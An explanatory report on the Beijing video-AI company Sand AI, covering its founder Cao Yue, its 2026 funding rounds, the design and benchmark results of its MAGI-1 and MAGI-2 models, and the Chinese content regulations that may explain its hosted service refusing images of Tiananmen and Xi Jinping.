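# Sand AI, the MAGI-1 video model and Chinese content censorship

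## What is Sand AI, and who founded and funds it?

Sand AI is a Beijing company that develops AI models that generate video. The computer-vision researcher Cao Yue founded it in January 2024, and in April 2025 the company released MAGI-1, a video model that anyone can download for free and run. TechCrunch reported that the version on Sand AI's website refused politically sensitive images, such as those of Tiananmen and of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

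A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished model, so that other people can run it on their own machines. A hosted service is a website or programming interface (API) through which the company runs the model for users and can check their inputs and the model's outputs. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of online content and generative AI services. Shortly before the Lunar New Year of 2026, the agency announced that it had removed more than 540,000 pieces of illicit AI content from Douyin, WeChat and Weibo and had taken action against over 13,000 accounts, according to ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem*.

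### Cao Yue's career

Cao was born in the 1990s and took all of his degrees at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He then worked at Microsoft Research Asia and later headed the vision model centre at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. These details come from *90后清华博士，3年干出一个AI独角兽* (2026), a profile on the Chinese finance portal 中金在线.

He is known mostly for Swin Transformer, a 2021 design for image recognition of which he was a joint first author. For decades the strongest vision systems had been convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across a picture and build up from edges to whole objects. The transformer, the design behind large language models, uses attention, which compares every piece of the input with every other piece. The computation this requires grows quickly with image size, because doubling a picture's width and height gives four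 times as many pieces and sixteen times as many comparisons.

Swin Transformer limits comparisons to small windows of the image. The next layer shifts the grid of windows so that information can pass between them, and deeper layers merge neighbouring patches to give both fine and coarse views of the picture. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the size of the image. This made transformers practical not only for identifying what a picture shows, but also for detection, which means locating each object, and segmentation, which means labelling every pixel.

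On its page *About Sand.ai*, the company describes Swin as the first general-purpose transformer backbone for visual recognition (the backbone is the part of a system that turns pixels into usable features) and says it beat the best convolutional networks on all of these tasks. The page is promotional, and on it the company also credits Cao with breaking the "monopoly" of North American technology giants in large vision models. Swin did win the Marr Prize, the best-paper award of the International Conference on Computer Vision, in 2021.

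Two related projects followed. Video Swin extends the windows across time as well as across the frame, so the network can process space and time together. SimMIM hides random patches of an image and trains the network to predict the missing pixels, which lets it learn from unlabelled images. All of this work concerns recognising images and video. Generating video was new to Cao when he started Sand AI, though Video Swin had dealt with how frames relate over time.

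Before founding Sand AI, Cao was the co-founder for algorithms at Light Years Beyond, a short-lived startup. It began in 2023, when Wang Huiwen, a retired co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced that he would put $50 million into a "Chinese OpenAI" and invited people to join him. Cao has said that Liang Wenfeng, who was then preparing to start DeepSeek, also came to see him, but he had already committed to Wang. Wang then left for health reasons, Meituan bought the company, and Cao went on to found Sand AI. Wang's family office later invested in it, which suggests that the two did not fall out.

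### Funding

Sand AI announced its largest funding round, a $200 million "A+" round, on 5 November 2026. In text published by 财经网 as *Sand.ai 完成2亿美元A+轮融资，10 个月累计融资3亿美元* (2026), the company says this was its third round of the year and brought the total raised to $300 million in ten months. It also claims to be a unicorn, a private company worth at least $1 billion. 罗 (2026) reported the same figures in the Beijing News that day, in *视频生成模型企业Sand.ai完成2亿美元A+轮融资*, and attributed them to the company. The year's other two rounds together raised more than $100 million. News of them broke on 22 June, when 第一财经 published *Sand.ai完成两轮合计超亿美元融资* (2026).

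An earlier report, from April 2026, described a raise of about $50 million. That money most likely belongs to one of the two rounds that Sand AI announced together in June. The company counts three rounds in 2026, those two and the $200 million round, so a separate April round would make four and push the total past the company's own. Adding every reported sum would give $350 million, which is almost certainly wrong.

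A second overlap involves Wangsu Science & Technology, an edge-computing and security company listed in Shenzhen. On 29 September, Wangsu disclosed a plan to invest 300 million yuan (about $44 million) in Sand AI. It later co-led the November round, so its 300 million yuan is part of the $200 million. 界面新闻's *网宿科技：拟3亿元投资视频生成模型公司Sand.ai* (2026) gives the terms. Wangsu would first lend the money to Shanghai Sandai Technology, a Chinese company in the group, as convertible debt and receive a warrant for A+ shares. It would then subscribe for preferred shares in the Cayman Islands parent.

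| Date of report | Amount | Investors | Source | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | Undisclosed | Matrix Partners China | Inferred from 财经网 | None with the 2026 total |
| April 2026 | About $50 million | Undisclosed | Press reports | Probably part of the June figure |
| 22 June 2026 | Over $100 million in two rounds | Lollapalooza Capital (Wang Huiwen's family office), Ubiquant's venture arm, Matrix Partners China, Sinovation Ventures | 第一财经, 中金在线 | Probably includes April |
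| 29 September 2026 | 300 million yuan | Wangsu | 界面新闻 | Part of the A+ round |
| 5 November 2026 | $200 million (A+) | CoStone Capital and Wangsu (leads), Jeneration Capital, Panlin Capital, Orient Securities Capital, Shandong railway funds, Pudong Venture Capital and other Shanghai state-backed investors, earlier shareholders | 财经网, 罗 | Includes September |

The first row is based on a statement by Matrix Partners China, which said in November that it had invested in Sand AI four rounds in a row. Only three rounds fall in 2026, so at least one came earlier. Matrix also said it had followed the company from its early technical work through the release of MAGI-1, which suggests that it first invested before April 2025. Neither Matrix nor Sand AI gave the amount of that first investment in the announcement. The $300 million therefore covers only 2026, and the company has raised an unknown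 amount more over its lifetime.

Wangsu's disclosure allows a rough check on the valuation. If 300 million yuan buys 4.3963% of the parent, the whole company is worth about 6.8 billion yuan once the investment is complete. That is almost exactly $1 billion at 2026 exchange rates, slightly under or over depending on the day, so the unicorn claim barely holds. The check is useful because most of the other funding figures come from the company and its backers, while Wangsu, as a listed company, is accountable to the stock exchange for what it discloses.

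Some of the new money is public. Pudong Venture Capital belongs to the government of Shanghai's Pudong district, and the Shandong railway funds joined as strategic investors. These investors arrived about a year and a half after the image refusals that TechCrunch reported, so their funding probably doesn't explain the refusals.

### Products and prices

Sand AI earns money from video tools for creators and from selling access to its models. Its products include Gaga, a video generator that the company markets for making lip-synced talking photos and digital presenters. On an undated page introducing Gaga, the company said it had fewer than thirty employees, including marketing staff.

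VidMuse, a broader tool for video creators, opened in January 2026. Sand AI says VidMuse's annual recurring revenue had passed $10 million two months later. Annual recurring revenue projects the current rate of subscription income over a year, so the claim amounts to a little over $800,000 a month at the time, not $10 million collected. Subscribers had also had little time to cancel. The company repeated the spring figure in its November announcement without giving a newer one. Sand AI presents VidMuse there as its own product, but labels it an "official partner" on its home page, *Introducing MAGI-2*.

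For most of its history, Sand AI has published its models as well as selling access to them. It released the weights of MAGI-1 in April 2025, of MagiHuman, which handles text, picture and sound together, in March 2026, and of a preview of MAGI-2 in August 2026. The finished MAGI-2, which took first place in a public ranking for turning still images into video, launched on 25 November 2026 through hosted services, without its weights. The company promised to release them as soon as it could, subject to applicable law and compliance requirements, according to 智东西's *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026), a launch article by a technology site that had tested the model in advance.

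The list price is 0.5 yuan (about seven US cents) per second of 1080p video, so a 30-second clip, the longest that MAGI-2 makes in one pass, costs 15 yuan. According to DoNews' *Sand.ai*, customers who can wait for batch processing pay 0.3 yuan per second, or 9 yuan for the same clip.

Sand AI said in its funding announcement that ten seconds of 1080p video cost it 0.5 yuan to generate. That number is similar to the price, but the price is for one second of video, and the cost applies to a compressed version of the August preview. The finished MAGI-2 uses four to five times as many parameters per step, so the difference between the two figures does not show the company's profit margin.

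### The competition

ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, makes the rival model Seedance. Both 智东西 and 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) put MAGI-2's price at a tenth of Seedance 2.5's, which implies that Seedance 2.5 costs about 5 yuan per second, or 150 yuan for a 30-second clip. The identical ratio in two launch-day articles probably comes from Sand AI's publicity. It also compares list prices, and large customers may well pay different prices, but the gap is wide enough that Seedance could be discounted substantially and still cost more.

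Sand AI is much closer in size to the other startups than to the platforms. Tsinghua alumnus Zhu Jun founded ShengShu Technology in early 2023, and its Vidu, released in April 2024, was the first video generator from a Chinese company. In April 2026, ShengShu raised 2 billion yuan ($293 million) in a round led by Alibaba Cloud (Mo and Kim, 2026, *Chinese Startup Raises $293 Million to Tackle AGI with World Model*). That is about as much as Sand AI raised in total in 2026. But ShengShu is spreading its money more widely, because it wants to build a "general world model" that simulates how people perceive and interact with their surroundings, and it has moved into robotics.

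Kling, the video business of the short-video platform Kuaishou, is much larger than Sand AI. Kuaishou said in July that Kling would raise nearly $3 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, and on 30 October it confirmed that about 19.8 billion yuan had arrived. Kling raised roughly ten times Sand AI's total for the year, at about eighteen times the valuation. The gap in sales looks even wider. Kling's revenue was more than 850 million yuan in the second quarter of 2026, over three times the figure a year earlier. That is around $40 million a month, against less than $1 million for VidMuse in the spring. The comparison is a little unfair to Sand AI because it leaves out API sales and any growth since March.

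Investors have funded the smaller companies anyway, partly because of the market for short serial dramas made for phones. China's broadcasting regulator counted nearly 550,000 of these online in the first ten months of 2026, about seventeen times the number for all of 2025, and AI productions made up more than 94% of them. 中金在线 reports that studios commonly buy from two or three model suppliers for the same series, to lower their costs and avoid depending on one company. A small supplier can therefore win business without displacing Kling or Seedance if it is good and cheap enough for studios to use as a second supplier.

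Sand AI also plans to spend part of its November funding on expanding abroad, where its content limits could affect its business. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese video companies draw a large share of their users from the Global South, and that heavy restrictions would make it hard to win customers outside China who expect the creative freedom foreign competitors offer.

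## How does MAGI-1 work, and how good was it?

MAGI-1 generates a video in one-second chunks of 24 frames, with each chunk conditioned on the ones before it. This approach is called autoregressive, and large language models write text in much the same way. Most video generators of early 2025 worked on all the frames of a clip together, which fixes the length in advance and makes the user wait until the whole clip is ready. Sand AI described MAGI-1's design in a technical report, *MAGI-1* (2025).

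### Compression and denoising

The main model works only on compressed video. A separate network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses the video by a factor of eight in width, eight in height and four in time, and later turns the finished result back into pixels. For a chunk at 1280 × 720, this replaces about 22 million pixels with a grid of 160 × 90 positions at six moments in time, or 86,400 positions. Each position holds more numbers than a pixel's three colour values, so the data shrinks by less than the 256-fold drop in positions. The compression still makes the rest of the process practical, because the computation needed for attention rises steeply with the number of positions.

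Generation starts from random noise in this compressed form. The model removes the noise in many small steps, a process known as denoising, and it learns how to do so through flow matching. During training, the program takes a real chunk x₁ and some random noise x₀ and mixes them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean chunk. The velocity is the rate at which the mixture changes as t grows:

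v = dxₜ/dt = x₁ − x₀

The network predicts the velocity v from the mixture, t, a text description and the earlier chunks. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true velocities.

Suppose one number in the grid is 0.2 in the noise and 1.0 in the clean chunk. Its velocity is 0.8, so 64 equal steps would each add 0.0125. A single large step would be enough if the network could predict that velocity perfectly from the start, but many different videos could fit the same noise, so its first predictions are a blurred average of them. Each small step narrows the possibilities and lets the network correct its prediction.

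### Several chunks at once

MAGI-1 begins each new chunk while the previous one is still partly noisy, whereas a simple autoregressive generator would finish one chunk before starting the next. It can work on up to four chunks at a time, with the earliest the cleanest and the latest the noisiest. Sand AI trained the model on chunks with the same staggered noise so that it would learn to continue from earlier chunks that were still partly noisy.

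The report gives the noise condition backwards, as tᵢ < tⱼ whenever chunk i comes before chunk j. Under the formula above, where a larger t means a cleaner chunk, that would make the earlier chunks noisier. The design requires tᵢ > tⱼ for i < j. One of the report's footnotes treats t = 0 as clean, so Sand AI probably mixed two conventions.

Attention follows the same order. Every position in a chunk can exchange information with every other position in it, but information passes between chunks only from earlier to later ones. A finished chunk therefore never changes, so the program can store and reuse its intermediate results. According to the *MAGI-1* report, peak resource use also stays constant however long the video becomes. That requires a limit on how far back attention reaches, which may make the model lose track of an object that left the picture long before.

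A ten-second clip has ten chunks, and each takes 64 denoising steps. Processing them one after another would take 640 rounds. If the chunks overlap, with a new one starting every 16 rounds, the last one starts after 144 rounds and finishes after 208. The first second of video is ready after 64 rounds, and another follows every 16 rounds, so playback could begin long before the clip is complete. The overlap reduces waiting time but not computation, since the model still carries out 640 denoising steps and the hardware has to run up to four of them at once.

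To reduce the computation itself, Sand AI used distillation, which trains a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps. The idea is that one large step should land where two smaller steps would. If d is the step size, the training target is

v(x, t, 2d) = ½[v(x, t, d) + v(x′, t + d, d)], where x′ = x + d·v(x, t, d)

The velocity for the double step is therefore the average of the velocities along the two single steps. Sand AI trained one model to run in 64, 32, 16 or 8 steps, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Sand AI Releases MAGI-1*, so users can trade quality for speed without switching models. At eight steps, the ten-second clip takes 80 chunk-steps instead of 640. Generators commonly run the network twice at each step, once with the text prompt and once without, and amplify the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. The distilled model produces the combined result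 in a single run.

Working in chunks also gives the user more control, because each chunk can have its own prompt. A person in the video can walk across a room in one second and sit down in the next. The drawback is that one large network has to both determine the action and refine the fine detail, using all of its parameters at every step. Sand AI lists combining these two tasks in one network among the limitations of its design.

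### Starting from a still image

MAGI-1 needed no separate training for image-to-video, where the model animates a picture the user supplies. It learns to continue a video from a clean opening, and a still image is a one-frame opening. The VAE compresses the picture, the program marks it as finished, and the model denoises the frames that follow.

The same procedure also lets MAGI-1 generate video from text alone, or extend an existing video when given several seconds of footage. The three tasks differ only in how much clean material the model has at the start, so one set of weights handles them all.

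### Release and hardware

Sand AI released the 24-billion-parameter version on 21 April 2025. The 4.5-billion-parameter version followed on 30 April, according to the news list in isl-org's *MAGI-1* (2025), a copy of Sand AI's code repository. The Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification, so anyone can build a product on the model without asking Sand AI's permission or going through its website.

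Hardware is the more serious barrier. ComfyUI Wiki lists eight Nvidia H100 or H800 data-centre processors for the full model. At two bytes per parameter, its 24 billion parameters take up 48 gigabytes of memory before any video is loaded, twice the capacity of an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. A distilled version that stores its numbers in eight bits runs on four H100s or eight RTX 4090s. The smaller model needs only one RTX 4090, so it is the one a well-equipped hobbyist could run at home.

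Sand AI's *MAGI-1* (2025) repository quickly drew developers' attention, with 3,184 stars and 178 forks on the code-sharing site GitHub by 30 May 2025. A star is a bookmark and is weak evidence of quality. A fork is a copy of the code under another account and is somewhat better evidence of use, though many people never run the projects they fork.

### Test results

Sand AI's human evaluation used 100 image-prompt pairs. Viewers compared clips from different models without knowing which model had made each one. MAGI-1 did slightly worse than Kling 1.6 and better than Hailuo, from the Chinese company MiniMax, and HunyuanVideo, Tencent's open model. Blind comparison is a sound method, but Sand AI chose the test material, and 100 pairs is a small sample. With one vote per pair, an even split has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the narrow loss to Kling could be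 due to chance.

VBench-I2V, an automated benchmark for image-to-video models, measures qualities such as smooth motion and faithfulness to the starting picture. MAGI-1 ranked first with a score of 89.28, and the next model scored 89.08. Few viewers would likely notice a 0.2-point difference.

MAGI-1's most striking result came from Physics-IQ, which tests whether a model can predict real events such as collisions and flowing liquids. The model is given the beginning of a filmed event and generates the rest, and the benchmark compares the generated motion with what really happened. MAGI-1 scored 56.02 when given three seconds of video. Given a single image, it scored 30.23, compared with 23.64 for Kling 1.6.

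Only the two image-based scores are directly comparable. A model that starts from video has far less to guess, because three seconds of video show whether a ball in mid-air is rising or falling, and how fast, while a photograph shows neither. ComfyUI Wiki nevertheless reported both of MAGI-1's scores together as beating a group of rivals that included Kling 1.6. For the score of 56.02, a fairer comparison is Google's VideoPoet, which also continued from video and scored 29.5. MAGI-1's video input may also have been longer than three seconds. A note in the *MAGI-1* report gives it as 96 frames, which is four seconds at 24 frames per second, and an extra second would make the task easier.

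MAGI-1 still has a clear lead of 6.6 points over Kling in the like-for-like comparison. Sand AI credits autoregressive generation, which may have helped because physical events also unfold in order, with later moments depending on earlier ones. But the comparison can't confirm this, because the competing models also differed in size and training data. MAGI-1 was a strong open model in the spring of 2025, roughly level with good commercial products, but its score of 30 out of 100 shows that it was still poor at physics.

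### MAGI-2 Preview

These results are now out of date. In October 2026, Kling 3.0, a newer model from the same family as Kling 1.6, ranked 18th of 23 on a leading image-to-video leaderboard, and Sand AI itself had moved to a different design.

MAGI-1 is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter at every step, so doubling its size roughly doubles the computation. In November 2025 the company decided to switch to a mixture of experts, according to 智东西's *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源！Sand.ai给视频生成Scaling找了条新路* (2026). In that design, a router sends each token, or piece of input, to a few of many small networks called experts, so the model can grow without a matching rise in computation per token. This matters more for video than for text because a clip of a few seconds can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

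The first result was MAGI-2 Preview, which Sand AI released with open weights on 5 August 2026. It has 114 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion for each token. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *MAGI-2 Preview*, 36 of the 40 layers split each token's representation into 12 parts, and each part has its own router, which picks 6 experts out of 256. Each of these layers therefore has 3,072 experts and uses 72 of them (2.3%) for each token. Each expert has just under a million parameters (three matrices of 256 × 1,280). Across the 36 layers, the experts account for about 109 billion of the 114 billion parameters.

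The unusual split mainly solves a problem with moving data between processors. 鹭羽 (2026), in *114B参数、6B激活，Sand.ai刚刚把全球首个千亿MoE视频生成模型开源了*, explains that an ordinary mixture of experts first chooses the experts, then sends each token to the processors that hold them. Using more experts per token means moving more data, and processors that hold popular experts get overloaded while others wait. In MAGI-2 Preview, each part of a token first goes to a fixed processor, where a router chooses among the local experts. The amount of data moved is therefore known in advance and doesn't grow with the number of experts in use.

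The Preview also generates sound. Text, video and audio tokens enter the same network as one sequence, so speech and lip movements can influence each other in every layer. Sand AI had tried this arrangement in MagiHuman. The model first generates a clip at 512 × 896, and a smaller second network raises it to 1080p.

In other ways the Preview is less flexible than MAGI-1. It produces only ten-second clips and requires eight Nvidia Hopper processors, the family that includes the H100. The download is about 307 gigabytes, according to the model card, *MAGI-2 Preview*. It includes a text encoder and video VAE from Alibaba's Qwen and Wan models, and an audio decoder from Stable Audio Open.

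In August, the Preview ranked sixth, with 1,100 points, on the *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company collects blind votes between pairs of clips and turns them into Elo ratings, a system used in chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Seedance 2.0 led with 1,191 points, which by the standard Elo formula means that viewers would prefer it to the Preview about 63% of the time. MiniMax H3, which also has open weights, was second with 1,184, so the Preview was not the highest-ranked open model.

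### MAGI-2

The full MAGI-2 followed on 24 November 2026 (25 November in Beijing). It has 480 billion parameters, about 28 billion of them active for each token. Sand AI trained it on 4 trillion tokens, roughly three times as many as it used for the Preview. A single request can include up to 20 images, videos and audio clips as references. These figures come from the launch announcement, *MAGI-2* (2026).

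| Model | Release | Parameters | Active per token | Weights | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGI-1 24B | 21 April 2025 | 24 billion | All | Open | 8 H100 or H800; fewer for the 8-bit version |
| MAGI-1 4.5B | 30 April 2025 | 4.5 billion | All | Open | 1 RTX 4090 |
| MAGI-2 Preview | 5 August 2026 | 114 billion | About 6 billion | Open | 8 Hopper processors |
| MAGI-2 | 24 November 2026 | 480 billion | About 28 billion | Promised | Hosted services only |

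In the announcement, Sand AI gives MAGI-2 an average Elo of 1150.3 over four tasks at Artificial Analysis, against 998.5 for the Preview. That gap corresponds to MAGI-2 winning about 71% of direct comparisons with the Preview. The Preview's 998.5 isn't directly comparable with its 1,100 in August, because the August rating covered one task and the later average covers four tasks on a new version of the test.

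Faisal (2026) reported in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* that, on image-to-video alone, MAGI-2 tied for first place within a day of its launch, with 1163 points. 智东西 described it as first outright, ahead of Seedance 2.5. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, and "joint first" is the safer description, because the top models' ratings are so close. In late October, before MAGI-2 launched, the six leading models in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* were within 15 points of one another, and each rating had a margin of error of 15 to 17 points.

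Two early testers examined qualities that the ratings don't measure. One of them, 智东西, asked for a 30-second scene in which an astronaut on a space station makes a video call to a daughter on Earth. The astronaut's suit and arm patch stayed the same even as the framing changed, and so did small details such as a red sticker on the girl's forehead. In long generated clips, faces and objects often change from shot to shot.

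The blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *AI视频模型也终于迎来了斩杀线，它的名字，叫MAGI-2*, tried harder to make the model fail. The camera work impressed the blogger most, and colleagues who compared clips blind also preferred MAGI-2's. In a physics test, sweets flying from a shattered jar broke up or blurred, and cola sprayed out in the wrong colour. MAGI-2 and every other model in the test failed to render a flight through a stairwell. The blogger rated the picture quality below Seedance 2.5's and called the sound the biggest flaw, with obviously artificial voices. Both testers had access before the launch, which usually depends on the company's goodwill, but the blogger's list of faults makes the praise more believable.

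The weights of MAGI-2 were not yet public on 2 December, when the launch announcement still gave their release only as "soon". Even if the weights are released, most users will still need a hosted service, because at two bytes per parameter the weights alone would take up 960 gigabytes, while eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. The small version of MAGI-1 is still the easiest Sand AI video model to run outside the company's control.

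## What did the hosted service block, and do Chinese rules explain it?

In April 2025, TechCrunch reported, based only on its own test, that Sand AI's hosted service blocked images of subjects such as Tiananmen and Xi Jinping. The finding is plausible because Kling had refused the same subjects the year before, but a single test can't show how reliably Sand AI's service blocked such images or whether it still does.

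In 2024 Kling returned error messages when users asked for videos about "Democracy in China", Xi Jinping or the Tiananmen Square protests, according to Digital Watch's *China's new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship*. Kling checked the wording of the prompt, so people could still make videos related to these subjects if they avoided naming them. To block an image, software has to recognise what it shows, for example by comparing it with known photographs or identifying a face. Both kinds of check are input filters, which refuse a user's text or image before it reaches the model.

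Kling was at first open only to people with Chinese phone numbers. By the time of the report, anyone with an email address could sign up, so the restrictions apparently applied to users outside China too. ChinaTalk observed in early 2026 that many Chinese models still tend to avoid subversive material, but this was a general remark about the industry, not a new test of Kling.

### The rules in force in April 2025

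Two Chinese regulations on AI-generated video already applied when TechCrunch published its report. The older one, the Deep Synthesis Provisions, took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for using AI to create or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The CAC (国家互联网信息办公室) issued the provisions, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), with the ministries for industry and public security.

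Article 10 closely fits the reported refusals. It requires a service to review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, using software or human moderators, and to keep a library of features for recognising illegal and "negative" content. When the service finds such content, it must act on it, save the records and report to the authorities. It must also take measures against the user, ranging from a warning to closing the account. Article 15 adds a security assessment for tools that generate faces or voices, or scenes that may involve national security or the image of the state.

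The second regulation, in force since 15 August 2023, is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in English from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Article 4 prohibits content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information.

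Article 9 holds the provider responsible as a producer of online content, which is a heavier burden than hosting what other people make. If the provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities.

Neither regulation mentions Tiananmen or Xi Jinping, so a company has to work out for itself which pictures might harm the nation's image. It has good reason to be strict when in doubt, because it is responsible for any video it makes from a picture that officials consider illegal, while refusing a harmless picture only means one fewer clip and perhaps an annoyed customer.

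### Filing with the regulator

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun recommend reading that phrase broadly. 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a service may qualify if its audience is open and unspecified, or if users can post or comment. A public video generator would almost certainly meet that test.

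The filing guide for companies in Guangzhou, 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, requires information on training data and content moderation, a list of blocked keywords, and test questions. Companies must also supply two kinds of test account, one with the added moderation policy and one without it, which lets officials compare what the model produces by itself with what the public would get. A company that fails the provincial review has to revise its documents or adjust the model before trying again.

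The provincial office where the company is registered does the first review, and the CAC in Beijing does the final one. *AI企业出海（二）* (刘, 段 and colleagues, 2026) reports that 796 generative AI services had completed the process by early 2026. The CAC publishes the list, and the Deep Synthesis Provisions require a company to display its filing number prominently on its site or app. An entry for Sand AI would be good evidence that it was offering a service to the mainland public. It is unclear whether the company had filed by April 2025, and Gaga's terms of service don't mention a filing.

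Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *China Trends and Developments* that the CAC may take down services that skip the process, especially those that have many users or generate illegal content. They also report that prosecutors have brought a criminal case against the founder of the AI service Alien Chat over pornographic content that its AI generated. App stores also do some of the enforcement. In July 2023, one leading store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT and referred their developers to the Deep Synthesis Provisions, according to 解 and 赵.

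### Rules added since

Since TechCrunch's report, China has extended the framework with labelling measures that came into force in September 2025. Under Article 2, they apply to providers already covered by the earlier regulations on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, according to the law firm Sidley's English translation, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, and embed data in the file to identify the provider and the item. Months later, ChinaTalk still found plenty of unlabelled AI video on Chinese social media.

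The 2026 additions matter less for political images. Measures in force since March require ethics reviews of AI work done in China, with an extra expert check for algorithms that can steer public attitudes. Companies that have already completed a filing with an ethics review can skip the expert check. A draft published in April would require services to label digital humans continuously on screen, which could affect Sand AI if it offered Gaga's digital presenters to the mainland public. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) covers both the measures and the draft.

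| Rules | In force | Who must comply | Main duties for a video service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | January 2023 | Services provided within China | Review inputs and results, verify identities, label content, file |
| Interim Measures | August 2023 | Services offered to the mainland public | Keep out banned content, remove and report it, assess security, file |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Providers under the earlier rules, and platforms that distribute content | Visible or audible labels, and data embedded in the file |
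| Ethics review measures | March 2026 | Institutions and companies doing AI work in China | Ethics review, with expert checks for high-risk work |
| Digital human measures | Draft, April 2026 | Services offering digital humans to the mainland public | Continuous on-screen label |

Only the first two can help explain refusals in April 2025. A labelling requirement would not have led to refusals anyway, since labels go on videos the service has generated.

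### What would happen to one uploaded image

Suppose someone in Shanghai uploads a photograph of the 1989 Tiananmen protests to a Chinese video service and asks it to make the crowd move. If the service lets people publish their clips, it must first verify the user's identity, for example through a mobile number or identity card. The service must then check the photograph and the text prompt. Its library might contain that exact photograph, or its software might recognise the scene. In either case, the service refuses the upload and keeps a record. If it judges the picture illegal, it also reports it and takes action against the user.

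If the filter misses the photograph, the model animates it and the service has to review the finished clip. This second check matters because a prompt can turn a harmless picture into a banned video, for example by adding tanks and protesters to a photograph of an empty square. If reviewers or their software catch the clip, the service must withhold it, and under the Interim Measures the company also has to correct the underlying problem, for instance by retraining the model. A clip that passes both checks goes to the user with its labels.

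Rejecting the photograph at upload is the cheapest way to comply, because the company spends no computing time on a clip it would have to discard and never makes a video for which it would be responsible. An upload filter therefore makes commercial sense wherever these rules apply, but Sand AI's later products appear to target people outside mainland China.

### Who runs the service, and for whom?

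Gaga's operator is SandAI Pte. Limited, which has an address in Singapore, according to SandAI's *Term of Service*. Customers pay in US dollars through Stripe or PayPal and can log in with Google or Discord, both of which China blocks. California law governs the contract. SandAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), which covers VidMuse, names the same operator and uses nearly identical wording.

Gaga's terms do not mention Chinese law or political content. They prohibit unlawful, hateful, pornographic and excessively violent material, and photographs of other people posted without permission. Sand AI reserves the right to screen or refuse any content but accepts no obligation to screen it beforehand. Its separate *Acceptable Use Policy* lets the company decide at its sole discretion whether a user has broken the rules. The company could therefore refuse a picture of Xi Jinping without citing any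 law.

These documents are weak evidence about April 2025. The VidMuse terms date from November 2025, Gaga's are undated, and both cover products released after the service TechCrunch tested. They also look like adapted boilerplate. According to Gaga's terms, the service operates from "facilities in the United States", although the operator's address is in Singapore, and the opening paragraph describes itself as a privacy policy. The terms also don't exclude people in mainland China, who could register with an email address if they could reach the site.

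Still, the service described in the terms doesn't match Chinese rules. Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires screening, which Gaga's terms make optional. Gaga may also include a public forum for sharing clips. Chinese law requires an identity check before users can publish, and signing in with Google or Discord doesn't provide one. If Sand AI had meant Gaga for the mainland public, it would have needed a different sign-up process.

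### Legal duty, caution or convenience

There are three likely explanations for the blocking, and more than one may be true.

Sand AI may have been obeying the law. If its service was open to the mainland public in April 2025, the company had to screen uploads. If the service was only for foreigners, it is less clear whether that duty applied. Susan Ning, a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, says in Asian Legal Business' *As Chinese AI apps sweep overseas markets* that a service exclusively for foreign users is "theoretically" exempt from filing in China. However, the duty to review images comes from a different regulation.

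Whether the Interim Measures apply depends on the audience, but Article 2 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions covers using deep synthesis technology to provide internet services "within the territory" of China. (AGORA's English translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), omits those words.) On one reading, a service that Sand AI ran from Beijing would have to review its users' pictures even if every customer lived abroad. On a narrower reading, the provisions cover only services for people in China. The wording alone doesn't settle which reading is right, and the answer may also depend on where the company kept its servers and which subsidiary ran the site.

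Caution could explain the refusals even if the law did not require them. Sand AI's founder and head office are in Beijing, where the authorities can easily reach them whatever contract a foreign customer has signed. Ning's word "theoretically" offers little reassurance to a startup whose service might produce an embarrassing video of China's leader. Sand AI also had a commercial reason to avoid trouble with regulators, because it would need their approval if it later wanted to offer a public service in China. Refusing to animate pictures of Xi would lose it very few foreign customers.

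The third possibility is that Sand AI used one moderation system for everyone. According to Asian Legal Business, Ning thinks separate data centres and overseas teams help companies comply with local rules but make operations more complex and expensive. Maintaining different filters for different countries would have been a distraction for a company as small as Sand AI. Kling's refusals fit this explanation, since Kuaishou apparently kept its restrictions when it opened the service to users without Chinese phone numbers.

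Convenience is only a partial explanation, however. The Guangzhou guide requires test accounts without the added moderation, so a company that files there must be able to switch it off for selected accounts. Doing the same for foreign users shouldn't be very difficult. If Sand AI had that ability and still left the filter on for them, it was probably also being cautious.

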